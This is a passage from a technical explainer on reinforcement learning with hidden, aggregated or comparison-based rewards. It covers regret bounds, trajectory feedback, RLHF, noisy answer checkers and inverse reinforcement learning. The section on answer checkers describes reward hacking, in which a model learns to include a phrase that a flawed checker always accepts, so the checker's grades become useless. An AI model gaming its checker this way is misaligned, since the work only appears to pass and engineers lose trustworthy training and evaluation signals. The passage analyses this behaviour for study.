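With $\gamma=0.9$, these totals are 5 and 9.5, so the regret is 4.5.

It may seem that the agent could avoid the problem by replacing the reward it can't see with its expected value, given everything it has observed. In this example, the expected reward is always 1/2. The substitution leaves the expected total of every policy unchanged, because averaging over what the agent doesn't know gives the same result whether one does it at each step or at the end. But it changes the regret:

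| Discounted total with $\gamma=0.9$ | Actual reward | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that can't tell the buttons apart | 5 | 5 |
| Someone who knows which button works | 9.5 | 5 |
| Regret | 4.5 | 0 |

After the substitution, the person who knows which button works gets 1/2 per step, as if they didn't know. Regret falls to zero because the calculation no longer includes what the agent loses by not knowing which button works.

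This problem arises because the expected value depends on what the agent knows. Replacing a noisy reward with its mean doesn't cause it, because the mean is a property of the environment and stays the same whatever the agent knows.

### Rewards that some experiment can estimate

Kosoy rules out such hopeless cases by requiring the reward function to depend only on differences that the agent could detect by some experiment. To make this precise, Kosoy describes each state by the probabilities of all future observations for every way the agent could act, and calls this description an instrumental state. The lamp being on and the lamp being off have the same description, so an instrumental reward function must give them the same reward.

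The reward function must also be continuous and preserve mixtures. If a state is indistinguishable from a lottery with a 30% chance of one state and a 70% chance of another, its reward must equal 0.3 times the first state's reward plus 0.7 times the second's.

Kosoy proves that for every reward function of this kind, there is an experiment that is certain to end and whose average result equals the reward of the state in which it began. Conversely, any experiment that is certain to end and has a bounded score defines such a reward function.

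For example, a robot has to sort gold and silver balls by weight but doesn't know which metal is heavier. It can see each ball's colour, but it can't tell whether a ball is in the right bin until it has weighed some.

An experiment can also destroy what it measures. Kosoy imagines an agent that uses levers to shape metal into paperclips inside a closed box. It can open a shutter to look inside, but opening it makes the machinery move chaotically and ruins the paperclips. The agent has to look occasionally to learn which levers work, and keep the shutter closed the rest of the time.

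Kosoy derives a regret bound for the case where the agent sees every state but has to learn the transitions to find out what the states are worth, as with the metal balls. The algorithm draws a plausible model of the environment, follows the best policy for that model for a random length of time, and then runs an experiment to estimate the reward. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the regret is at most of order

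$$\sqrt[3]{(\tau+t_{\mathrm{est}})(D_{\mathrm{MB}}+1)(D_{\mathrm{RVO}}+1)\,(1-\gamma)\ln\tfrac{1}{1-\gamma}}.$$

Here $t_{\mathrm{est}}$ is the longest average duration of an experiment, and $\tau$ measures how much the agent can lose by starting from a bad state. The bound requires $\tau$ to be finite, which excludes traps. $D_{\mathrm{MB}}$ and $D_{\mathrm{RVO}}$ measure how complicated the possible reward functions are.

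This is the regret per step. A discount factor of $\gamma$ corresponds to a horizon of about $T=1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, so the regret per step is of order $T^{-1/3}$ and the total is of order $T^{2/3}$, ignoring logarithms. The proof also gives a second term, of order $\sqrt T$ in total, which has the same form as the bound for visible rewards and depends on how complicated the transitions are. Kosoy warns that this second term may matter in practice, because a realistic model can have exponentially many states.

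### Four rates of regret

Partial monitoring is the study of bandit problems in which the agent may not see its payoff. These problems fall into four classes, based on how fast the worst-case regret grows. Krueger and colleagues cite this classification for problems with two possible outcomes. The examples below use levers, and the last column ignores constants.

| Class | Regret over $T$ pulls | Example | Regret for $T=1{,}000{,}000$ |
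|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0 | One lever is best whatever happens | 0 |
| Easy | $\sqrt T$ | The agent sees every payoff | 1,000 |
| Hard | $T^{2/3}$ | Each look at a payoff costs a fee | 10,000 |
| Hopeless | $T$ | The agent never sees a payoff | 1,000,000 |

The second and third rows differ because of how much the agent loses while telling two similar levers apart, which takes on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ observations if their means differ by $\Delta$. When payoffs are visible, each pull of the worse lever loses only $\Delta$, so the total loss is about $1/\Delta$. When the agent must pay a fee $c$ to see each payoff, the fees total about $c/\Delta^2$, because the fee does not shrink as the levers become more similar.

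If the agent doesn't learn which lever is better, it may lose $\Delta T$. Regret is largest at the gap $\Delta$ where the agent loses as much by learning as by not learning. When payoffs are visible, this gap is $\Delta=1/\sqrt T$ and the regret is $\sqrt T$. When the agent must pay a fee $c$ to see a payoff, the gap is $\Delta=(c/T)^{1/3}$ and the regret is $c^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. An agent that already knew the mean payoffs would have no regret in either case.

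Regret can still grow like $\sqrt T$ when rewards are hidden at random. Suppose the agent sees each payoff for free with probability $\rho$, whichever lever it pulls. It then needs $1/\rho$ times as many pulls to see the same number of payoffs, but each pull still loses only $\Delta$, so the regret is of order $\sqrt{T/\rho}$. If 95% of payoffs are hidden, the regret is about 4.5 times as large as with visible payoffs. Over enough pulls, even a small fee for each observation increases regret more than this does.

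Kosoy's results fit this pattern. In the lamp example, the regret is $\gamma/(2(1-\gamma))$, or about $T/2$, which matches the hopeless class. When an experiment can estimate the reward, the regret bound has the $T^{2/3}$ rate of the hard class. Kosoy's agent faces the same trade-off as one that pays a fee, because experiments take time the agent could have spent earning rewards.

This comparison has limits. The four classes describe problems with a single state, while Kosoy's agent also has to learn transitions. Kosoy proves only an upper bound, so some algorithm might do better. The classes also describe regret on the worst problem for each $T$, whereas Kosoy fixes the probabilities of the possible environments and then lets the horizon grow, which can make learning much easier. For example, suppose an agent loses some reward each time it looks, but knows that the levers' mean rewards differ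 by at least 0.1. Then a number of looks that grows like $\log T$ is enough, so its regret also grows only like $\log T$.

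## Rewards seen only as totals or comparisons

A street musician plays three sets a day, each at the station, in the market or in the park, and counts the coins in the hat every evening. Unlike the household robot whose owner is out, the musician misses no reward, but the total doesn't show how much each set earned.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020) study agents that see only the states they visited, the actions they took and the total reward after each episode. They argue that people often can't give more detailed feedback. Someone asked to score every moment of a car journey might refuse or take too long, and app users asked to rate every screen may lose patience and give lower ratings.

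### Working out single rewards from totals

Suppose the musician records three days:

| Day | Sets | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Station, station, market | 80 |
| Tuesday | Station, market, market | 70 |
| Wednesday | Station, market, park | 90 |

Write $r_S$, $r_M$ and $r_P$ for the mean earnings of a set at the station, in the market and in the park. If earnings never varied, the totals would give three equations:

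$$2r_S+r_M=80,\qquad r_S+2r_M=70,\qquad r_S+r_M+r_P=90.$$

Doubling Monday's equation and subtracting Tuesday's gives $3r_S=90$. A set therefore earns 30 at the station, 20 in the market and 40 in the park. The best plan is to play all three sets in the park and earn 120, although the musician has never done this.

Real earnings vary, so Efroni and colleagues look for the rewards that fit the totals best:

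$$\hat r=\arg\min_r\ \sum_k\Big(v_k-\sum_{s,a}d_k(s,a)\,r(s,a)\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_{s,a}r(s,a)^2.$$

Here $v_k$ is the total reward in episode $k$, and $d_k(s,a)$ is the number of times the agent took action $a$ in state $s$ during that episode. The penalty $\lambda$ keeps the estimates small where the data contain little information.

Regression on totals needs more data than averaging separate counts. If the earnings of each set vary independently with a standard deviation of 10, the estimate of $r_S$ from these three totals has a standard deviation of about 13. If the musician had counted the coins after every set, the average of the four station sets would have a standard deviation of 5. Matching that precision with totals would take nearly seven times as many days.

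If the musician plays one set in each place every day, regression can't determine the earnings from each place. The total of 90 could come from earnings of 30, 20 and 40, or just as well from 80, 5 and 5. More days of data help only if the musician varies the schedule.

Some ambiguity about rewards doesn't affect which choice is best. Suppose the first set always has to be at the station and the other two in the market or the park. Earnings of 30 at the station, 20 in the market and 40 in the park then give the same total for every possible day as earnings of 50, 10 and 30. Daily totals therefore can't show which earnings are correct, but in both cases it is best to spend the rest of the day in the park.

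### The effect on regret

The value of a policy $\pi$ is $\sum_{s,a}d_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)$, where $d_\pi(s,a)$ is the average number of times it takes action $a$ in state $s$ per episode. An agent that knows the transitions can compute these averages for every policy. It then faces a linear bandit problem, in which each policy is a lever whose mean payoff is a weighted sum of the same unknown rewards.

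For this case, Efroni and colleagues prove a regret bound of order $SAH\sqrt K$. With per-step rewards, the earlier calculation for reward bonuses gives a bound of order $\sqrt{SAHK}$. For 100 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, the two bounds are $4{,}000\sqrt K$ and about $63\sqrt K$.

Before each episode, the optimistic algorithm behind the first bound has to solve a problem that is computationally hard in general. A more practical version adds random noise to the estimated rewards and plans as usual, which raises the bound to $(SA)^{3/2}H\sqrt K$. If the transitions are also unknown, the bound becomes $S^2A^{3/2}H^{3/2}\sqrt K$. In the example, this last bound exceeds the most the agent could lose until about 64 billion episodes. Efroni and colleagues leave open how much of this is necessary.

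Lancewicki and Mansour (2025), in *Near-optimal Regret Using Policy Optimization in Online MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback*, study adversarial losses with known transitions. They prove that when the learner sees only totals, the best possible regret is $H^2\sqrt{SAK}$ up to logarithmic factors, provided that $SA$ is at least $H^2$. With per-step losses it is $H\sqrt{SAK}$, so seeing only totals multiplies the regret by $H$.

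Lancewicki and Mansour's algorithm estimates $U(s,a)$, the expected loss of the whole episode given that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, so it doesn't need to reconstruct the single losses. Standard methods estimate $Q(s,a)$, the expected loss from the current step onwards, but here the agent sees only the episode's total. What happened before a step doesn't depend on the action chosen at that step, so in any given state $U$ and $Q$ differ by the same amount for every action and rank the actions identically. Similarly, the musician could compare the totals from days with a second set in the park with those from otherwise similar days with a second set in the market.

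Other work extends these results to larger state spaces and coarser feedback. *Near-Optimal Regret in Linear MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* (2024) gives algorithms for linear MDPs whose regret grows like $\sqrt K$. *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2021) shows that a single "good" or "bad" label per episode is enough for regret to grow more slowly than $K$, if the labels follow a parametric model.

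### Learning from recorded outcomes

Many datasets record only how an attempt ended, such as whether a patient recovered. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) shows how to convert a dataset that has only total rewards into one with per-step rewards. The conversion increases the error by at most a polynomial factor in the horizon, as long as the data cover the states and actions that matter.

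*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) finds that, with good coverage, an agent needs on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ recorded episodes if each has one label whose mean is the total reward, and that this power of $H$ is exact. Ren and Xie compare this with a lower bound of $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ for per-step rewards.

A chain of $H$ steps with two actions at each step shows where $H^4$ comes from. Suppose each episode is labelled $H$ for a pass or 0 for a fail, with the probability of passing set so that the label's mean equals the episode's total reward. The label's standard deviation can then be of order $H$, so from $n$ episodes with randomly chosen actions, the agent can compare the two actions at any one step only to within about $H/\sqrt n$. If the true differences are about this size, the agent may choose wrongly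 at a large share of the $H$ steps and lose on the order of $H^2/\sqrt n$. Setting this loss equal to $\varepsilon$ gives $n=H^4/\varepsilon^2$.

If each reward were seen separately, the error at each step of this chain would be $1/\sqrt n$, and $H^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes would be enough. For 10 steps and an error of 0.5, that is 400 episodes instead of 40,000. Part of the difference comes from the noise in the label. If the label were the plain sum of ten independent rewards, its standard deviation would be of order $\sqrt H$, and the same calculation would give $H^3/\varepsilon^2$, or 4,000 episodes.

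These results assume that the goal is a sum. Suppose instead that each of 20 steps has one right action out of two, and an attempt succeeds only if all 20 actions are right. Random attempts succeed about once in a million, so 10,000 recordings of them have about a 1% chance of containing a success. Ren and Xie prove that any algorithm may need on the order of $2^H$ recordings for this kind of goal with $H$ steps, even though the right action at each step appears in about half of them. If the recordings showed whether each action was right, a single one would reveal all 20 right actions, because a wrong action identifies the other one as right.

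### A sum that hides the useful signal

Even when the goal is a sum, totals can require exponentially more data. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, prove this with an example that has only two steps and known, deterministic transitions. The agent first chooses a direction $a$ from a large set of unit vectors in $d$ dimensions, and its second action has no effect. With a hidden direction $v$ and a threshold $b$, the rewards of the two steps are

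$$r_1=\tfrac13\big[1+\langle a,v\rangle+\max(0,\langle a,v\rangle-b)\big],\qquad r_2=\tfrac13\big[1-\langle a,v\rangle\big].$$

The inner product $\langle a,v\rangle$ is 1 if $a$ equals $v$ and falls as the angle between them grows. The second reward therefore works like the hints in a game of hot and cold, and an agent that sees it can find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best in about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. But in the total, the hints cancel:

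$$r_1+r_2=\tfrac23+\tfrac13\max(0,\langle a,v\rangle-b).$$

The directions in the set are far enough apart that the total is exactly 2/3 for every choice except $v$, so the agent has to try the directions one by one. Their number can grow exponentially with $d$. With $d=200$ and $b=2/3$, the set can contain about 400 quadrillion directions. If the agent saw per-step rewards, about 4 million episodes would be enough for an error of 0.1, ignoring constants. An agent that knew the reward function would choose $v$ in the first episode.

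Chen, Jia and colleagues also give an algorithm that learns from totals. Its sample complexity is within about a factor of $H$ of that of a standard algorithm for per-step rewards. This sample complexity depends on coverability, which measures how many different places the agent's policies can lead to. In a tabular MDP, coverability is at most $SA$, so learning from totals doesn't make the sample complexity grow exponentially with $S$ and $A$. In the example above, coverability is as large as the number of directions.

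Their algorithm chooses its reward estimates and its plan together. Fitting the rewards first and planning afterwards can fail permanently, even without noise. Consider two steps, with a choice only at the second, and two reward functions that the agent considers possible:

| Reward function | First step | Second step, action 1 | Second step, action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
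| False | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

If the agent has only tried action 2, it has seen a total of 0.39, which fits both functions perfectly. If its regression returns the false function, the agent keeps choosing action 2 and never gets evidence against that function. An optimistic agent considers both functions and tries action 1, because the true function predicts a total of 0.40 for it. It receives 0.40 instead of the 0.38 that the false function predicts, and rules that function out.

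### From rewards to comparisons

People often find it easier to say which of two attempts is better than to score either one. The usual model of such judgements is the Bradley–Terry model. If the attempts have total rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, then

$$P(\text{first preferred})=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r_1-r_2))}.$$

| Difference $r_1-r_2$ | Chance that the person prefers the first attempt |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
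| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 5 | 99.3% |
| 10 | 99.995% |

The formula uses only the difference between the two totals, so totals of 3 and 2 produce the same comparisons as totals of 103 and 102. Comparisons therefore can't show whether a constant has been added to every total. Such a constant doesn't affect the choice of policy, because it changes every policy's value equally. It does matter when deciding whether the best attempt is worth making at all.

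The randomness in people's answers helps the agent learn how much better one attempt is than another. Suppose attempt A is better than B, and B is better than C. One policy always produces B, while another produces A or C with equal probability. If people always chose the better attempt, the agent would learn the order but not whether B is closer to A or to C, so it couldn't choose between the policies. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 88% of the time, the model puts B one point below A and two points above C, so always producing B is the better policy.

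Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, prove that the best policy can indeed be impossible to identify if people answer without noise. The same is true if the agent doesn't know the formula that connects reward differences to probabilities. ("RLHF" stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

People's preferences may also be circular, so that they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No reward function can produce such preferences. For this case, Wang, Liu and Jin look for a randomised policy that people prefer to any other at least half the time. If preferences depend only on how an episode ends, the agent can find such a policy by running two algorithms for adversarial MDPs against each other, each rewarded when people prefer its result.

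### How many questions people have to answer

When the Bradley–Terry model holds, Wang, Liu and Jin can turn an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm into one that learns from comparisons. They place a program between the agent and the people, which keeps a set of all reward functions that fit the answers so far. Whenever the agent needs a reward, the program does the following:

1. It checks whether the remaining reward functions nearly agree on this reward, relative to a fixed reference attempt. If they do, it returns their answer without asking anyone.
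2. Otherwise, it asks people to compare the new attempt with the reference attempt many times.
3. It converts the share of wins into a reward. If the new attempt wins 73% of the comparisons, its reward is 1 more than the reference.
4. It removes reward functions that no longer fit.

The agent needs as many episodes as it would with ordinary rewards, as long as its algorithm tolerates small reward errors. The additional burden falls on the people. For a tabular MDP in which they compare single steps, the guarantee is $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ episodes and

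$$\frac{H^2S^2A^2}{\alpha^2\varepsilon^2}$$

comparisons, where $\alpha$ is the smallest slope of the Bradley–Terry curve over the possible reward differences. With 100 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and an error of 0.5, this comes to 1.6 million episodes and about 1.7 billion comparisons.

The number is so large because the program has to learn 400 unrelated rewards. If the reward is a weighted sum of 10 known features, the number of comparisons needed for the guarantee falls to about a million, however many states the environment has. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also finds that, for agents that explore before anyone compares their attempts, the number of comparisons depends on how complicated the reward is and not on the transitions.

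An agent can also accept more regret in return for fewer questions. The algorithm in Wu and Sun (2024), *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, draws random reward functions that are plausible given the data and asks for a comparison only when these functions disagree about it. Over $T$ rounds, the regret is of order $T^{1-\beta}$ and the number of questions is of order $T^{2\beta}$, where the user chooses $\beta$ up to 1/2. For a million rounds and ignoring other factors, $\beta=1/2$ gives a regret of 1,000 and a million questions, while $\beta=1/4$ gives a regret of about 32,000 and 1,000 questions. For comparison, Wu and Sun note that OpenAI used about 30,000 human judgements to train its language model InstructGPT.

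The number of comparisons needed to tell two answers apart also depends on what they are compared with. Suppose two good answers are worth 8 and 9, and an old, poor answer is worth 0. The good answers beat the poor one in 99.97% and 99.99% of comparisons. Each good answer must be compared with the poor one about 41,000 times for the difference between these rates to exceed twice its standard error. Comparing the two good answers directly takes about 15 comparisons.

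Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, point out that for this reason, earlier guarantees for training language models online require a number of comparisons that grows exponentially with the range of rewards. Their algorithm works in stages, using the model from the previous stage as the opponent, so the opponent improves along with the model. This reduces the growth in comparisons from exponential to polynomial.

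### Language models know their transitions

When a language model writes a text, the transitions are known, because each action appends a token (a word or part of a word) to the text so far. But the reward, such as how much a person would like the finished answer, is unknown. This is the reverse of the usual theoretical setting, in which the agent is given the rewards and has to learn the transitions.

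The standard way of training on comparisons has two stages, which Chen, Chen and colleagues describe. Engineers first fit a reward model, a neural network that assigns a score to each answer, so that the scores explain people's choices under the Bradley–Terry formula. They then train the language model to achieve high scores, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for departing from the original model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. For a question $x$ and an answer $y$, the policy that maximises the score minus the penalty is

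$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The last term is practically impossible to compute because it involves every possible answer. But it is the same for all answers to a question, so it cancels in the difference between two answers' rewards. It is an example of the constant that comparisons leave undetermined. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses this cancellation to train the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

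With the same penalty for moving away from the original model, deliberate exploration may be unnecessary. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that if a model follows its current best estimate, without any optimism, its regret grows only like $\log T$. The bound contains a factor that grows exponentially as the penalty gets weaker.

A model that also knew the reward function would still have to find a good answer among an enormous number of possible texts. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives a lower bound on the number of grades needed by algorithms that can only generate texts and have finished ones graded. If the original model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, such an algorithm needs on the order of 10,000 grades in the worst case. Grades for partial answers can greatly shorten the search, as in the earlier example where 20 actions all had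 to be right.

Tool use brings back unknown transitions. When a model sends a search query, runs a program or asks the user a question, the next part of the text comes from outside, and the model can't compute it in advance. A file may be missing, or a website may have changed. The model then has to learn both what its actions will do and how good the result is, often from a single grade at the end.

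For deterministic transitions, Chen, Jia and colleagues have a simpler method that needs no separate reward estimate. Each step's reward equals the value of the chosen action minus the value of the next state, so the agent can fit its value estimates directly to the totals. If a tool can return different results for the same request, this equality holds only on average, and the method's guarantee no longer applies.

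### Reward models and answer checkers

For some tasks, a program can grade the answer, for example by comparing the result of a calculation with the correct number or by running tests on code. Training on these grades is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

| | Learned reward model | Checking program |
|---|---|---|
| What it computes | An estimate of how much people would like an answer | Whether the answer passes a fixed test |
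| What the engineers know | They can compute any score, but they don't know the preferences it estimates | They can read the rule and usually know the correct answer or the tests |
| What the language model gets in training | A score for each answer it writes | A grade for each answer it writes |
| Is the grade deterministic? | Yes for a fixed network, although the human judgements behind it are noisy | Usually, unless the tests behave randomly or another language model does the checking |

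In both columns, the engineers have a known reward in the strict sense, since they can grade any text, while the language model usually has only a sampled reward. The grade may still differ from what the engineers want. A reward model makes mistakes on answers unlike the ones people compared, and a checker may reject a correct answer in an unusual format or accept a program with a bug that no test covers.

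Suppose a checker accepts a wrong answer with probability $f_+$ and rejects a correct one with probability $f_-$, and that these rates are the same for all answers. A correct answer then has a mean grade of $1-f_-$ and a wrong one $f_+$. The difference is

$$J=1-f_--f_+.$$

If $J$ is positive, the mean grade is $J$ times the true reward, plus a constant, so the best policy stays the same. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) concludes that training with a positive $J$ mostly just takes longer. If $J$ is zero or negative, more training can't help and may make the model worse. By the same reasoning as for the two levers, the number of graded answers needed grows roughly like $1/J^2$, so $J=0.1$ needs about 100 times as many as $J=1$. *Rate or Fate?* also says that, for the same $J$, accepting wrong answers often does more damage than rejecting correct ones.

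Engineers who know a checker's error rates can correct for them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) proposes two ways. The first replaces each grade $g$ with $(g-f_+)/J$, where $f_+$ is the fraction of wrong answers that pass, $f_-$ is the fraction of correct answers that fail, and $J=1-f_+-f_-$. With $f_+=0.1$ and $f_-=0.2$, a pass becomes 1.29 and a fail −0.14, so correct answers average 1 and wrong ones 0. The second adjusts the training updates and needs only $f_-$. Both help most when the error rates are nearly constant, but in real checkers they often vary.

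*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) studies random errors in test results on programming tasks. The experimenters first made sure that the reference solutions passed all tests, then trained models while flipping test results with probability $p$. They compared four error patterns, from flipping each result independently to flipping all results or none. Wrong and correct results were equally likely to flip, so for a single test $J=1-2p$.

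Small error rates on single tests can add up. If a program has to pass ten tests and each result flips independently with probability 0.05, a correct program passes 60% of the time. A program that should fail exactly one test passes 3% of the time, so $J$, the difference between the two pass rates, is about 0.57.

The flips in these experiments were new each time a problem came up, so a model couldn't learn to cause them. Systematic errors, by contrast, change the mean grade of particular answers, and therefore which policy is best. Suppose a checker accepts every answer that contains a certain phrase, and at first only 1% of wrong answers contain it. If the checker makes no other errors, $J$ is 0.99. Once the model has learned to use the phrase every time, the checker accepts every answer, so $J$ falls to zero.

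*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) describes three possible results of systematic errors in an answer checker. If the checker's only error is rejecting some correct answers, the model can learn to avoid the formats that cause this and keep improving, so the errors only delay training. If the checker accepts wrong answers that share an easily learned feature, performance often stops improving, and it can collapse if that feature also conflicts with solving the task.

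An error rate measured before training may therefore be a poor guide to error rates later in training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such studies, describes a checker that grades answers without seeing the correct solution. The checker rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. To keep $J$ above zero with the stronger model, it would have to accept more than 83% of correct answers. Yet it wrongly rejected 49% of correct answers on the hardest quarter of the problems, compared with 0.6% on the easiest quarter. These figures come from fixed collections of answers. According to the review, nobody has directly measured how often models in training produce wrong answers that a checker accepts.

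## Acting while the reward is still being inferred from people

Scores, comparisons and test results are all evaluations of the agent's work, but people also reveal what they want through their own actions. For example, a driving program can learn from watching a skilled driver slow down near schools, even if nobody grades its own driving.

Inverse reinforcement learning means working out a reward function from behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defines it for a person who acts optimally in an MDP. A program that inferred a driver's reward function could plan a route through a city the driver has never visited, whereas a program that copied the driver would be useful only in situations where someone has watched the driver act. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, notes that engineers already use inferred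 rewards to guide self-driving vehicles in unfamiliar surroundings.

### Many rewards explain the same behaviour

Suppose a researcher watches Sam, who parties when healthy and rests when sick. The researcher knows how each choice affects Sam's health and how much he discounts the future, but not his rewards. All three of these reward functions make Sam's behaviour optimal:

| Reward function | Healthy, relax | Healthy, party | Sick, relax | Sick, party |
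|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam's real rewards | 7 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| All zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sam likes whatever he does | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A reward function that is zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour and gives an agent no guidance. The third function is wrong because it rewards Sam for resting when he is sick, as if he enjoyed it. He would rather party, and rests only to get well.

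Watching Sam for longer doesn't help, but random variation in his choices does. A common model assumes that people choose action $a$ in state $s$ with probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}$, where $Q$ is the action's long-run value and $\lambda$ measures how random their choices are. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, use a version in which people also value variety in their choices. They prove that the reward functions that produce a policy $\pi$ are exactly those of the form

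$$r(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s'),$$

where $v$ can be any function of the state. Each choice of $v$ is a different guess about how much the person values each state, so one number per state remains unknown.

With $\lambda=1$, Sam parties on 63% of healthy weekends and rests on 87% of sick ones. His two states leave two unknown numbers. One is a constant that the researcher could add to all rewards. The other is $D$, the value of being healthy minus the value of being sick. All of these possibilities fit Sam's choices perfectly:

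| $D$ | Extra reward for partying when healthy | Extra reward for partying when sick |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | −1.93 |
| 6 | 1.74 | −0.01 |
| 12.3 (Sam's real value) | 3.00 | 2.00 |

Suppose Sam gets a medicine that gives him the same chance of recovery whether he rests or parties. His choice when sick then depends only on what he enjoys. He would party on 88% of sick weekends according to the last row, but on 13% according to the first. A robot that had inferred the first row would keep him at home.

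### What more data can and cannot settle

The medicine creates a second environment, and watching Sam in both determines $D$. If he parties on 88% of sick weekends, $D$ must be 12.3, and only the additive constant remains unknown. Cao and colleagues prove that the reward can be identified up to a constant by observing behavior in two sufficiently different environments, or by observing two people who have the same rewards but whose discounting differs in a sufficiently informative way.

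In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turn this condition into a test users can run. They arrange the transition probabilities and discount factors in a matrix with two columns per state. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the matrix has rank $2S-1$, where $S$ is the number of states. Sam's problem passes the test with any two different discount factors.

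The test requires known discount factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) tried to infer them along with the rewards. In a toy problem with two experts, every pair of discount factors had a reward function that fitted the experts' behaviour, but about 40% of these functions generalised badly to new tasks.

Some rewards can't be fully inferred, however many people the researcher watches. If Sam is happier on sunny days whatever he does, the researcher can't tell from his choices how much happier he is. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is never fully identifiable when some part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of everything else. This may not matter in practice. In a gridworld where wind pushed the agent around, data from four experts under different winds were enough to compute the best policy for any other wind distribution,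 although the reward remained unidentified.

Rewards that depend on the next state add another ambiguity. Suppose an action leads to a shop or a café with equal probability. A reward of 1 for reaching either place has the same mean as 100 for the shop and −98 for the café. In a new town where the action always leads to the café, its reward could be 1 or −98. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that behaviour in one environment does not limit the mean reward of an action whose transitions change.

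| What one person's behaviour leaves open | Do more environments or discount factors help? | Can it change the best policy elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|
| A constant added to every reward | No | Not in a task that never ends |
| The scale of the rewards, if the person never errs | No | No |
| Whether an action is attractive now or for what follows | Yes, if they differ enough | Yes |
| How a mean reward divides among the next states | Different transitions can help | Yes |
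| Rewards for things nobody can affect | No | Only if the agent can affect them there |

The third row includes potential-based shaping, which changes rewards without changing the best policy. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the limits for a single environment to continuous states and actions.

A researcher who can design the environments needs surprisingly few of them. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) give an algorithm for which the number of environments grows only like $\log(d/\varepsilon)$ for a reward function on $d$ states and an error of $\varepsilon$. Outside information can also help. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, even the constant is identifiable if some known policy has an expected reward of zero in every state. For a shopper, that policy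 might be buying nothing.

### How many demonstrations it takes

Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, avoid the ambiguity by trying to learn the whole set of reward functions that make the person's policy optimal. In an episode with $H$ steps, each such function has the form

$$r_h(s,a)=V_h(s)-\sum_{s'}P_h(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{h+1}(s')-A_h(s,a)\,\mathbf 1[\text{the person never takes } a \text{ in } s],$$

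where $V$ is a value function and $A\ge0$ is a penalty for actions the person avoids. The agent can choose $V$ and $A$ freely, so it only has to learn which actions the person takes and the average value of the next state. Reward-free exploration requires the same averages for every possible $V$, and the extra factor of $S$ appears here for the same reason.

If the agent has recordings of the person's own episodes, on the order of $H^3S\log\mathcal N/\varepsilon^2$ episodes are enough to estimate how much the person's policy earns under each reward function. The term $\log\mathcal N$ measures how many value functions the agent has to cover and is at most about $S$. With 100 states, 10 steps and an error of 0.5, the leading term is 40 million episodes for all value functions, but about 400,000 for a small fixed set.

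The algorithm also subtracts a margin of error from each reward. Otherwise, an action that the person rarely took could look attractive merely because the agent knows little about it.

To cover every policy, the agent has to explore for itself and ask what the person would do. The bound on the number of episodes is then $H^4S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ for $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode, a factor of $H$ above the best rate for reward-free exploration. But the proof requires $\varepsilon$ to be at most $H^{-9}(SA)^{-6}$, which is about $2\times10^{-25}$ for 100 states, 4 actions and 10 steps. The bound therefore describes how the number of episodes grows, not how many a real system would need.

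Zhao and colleagues conclude that inverse reinforcement learning from recordings is "no harder than standard RL", which holds up to the factor $\log\mathcal N$. Their result is about estimating the set of possible reward functions. The agent cannot learn which of these is the person's own from recordings of one environment, however many it has. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead selects one compatible reward function by least squares and studies how errors in the estimated policy affect that function.

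### Helping someone whose goal is unknown

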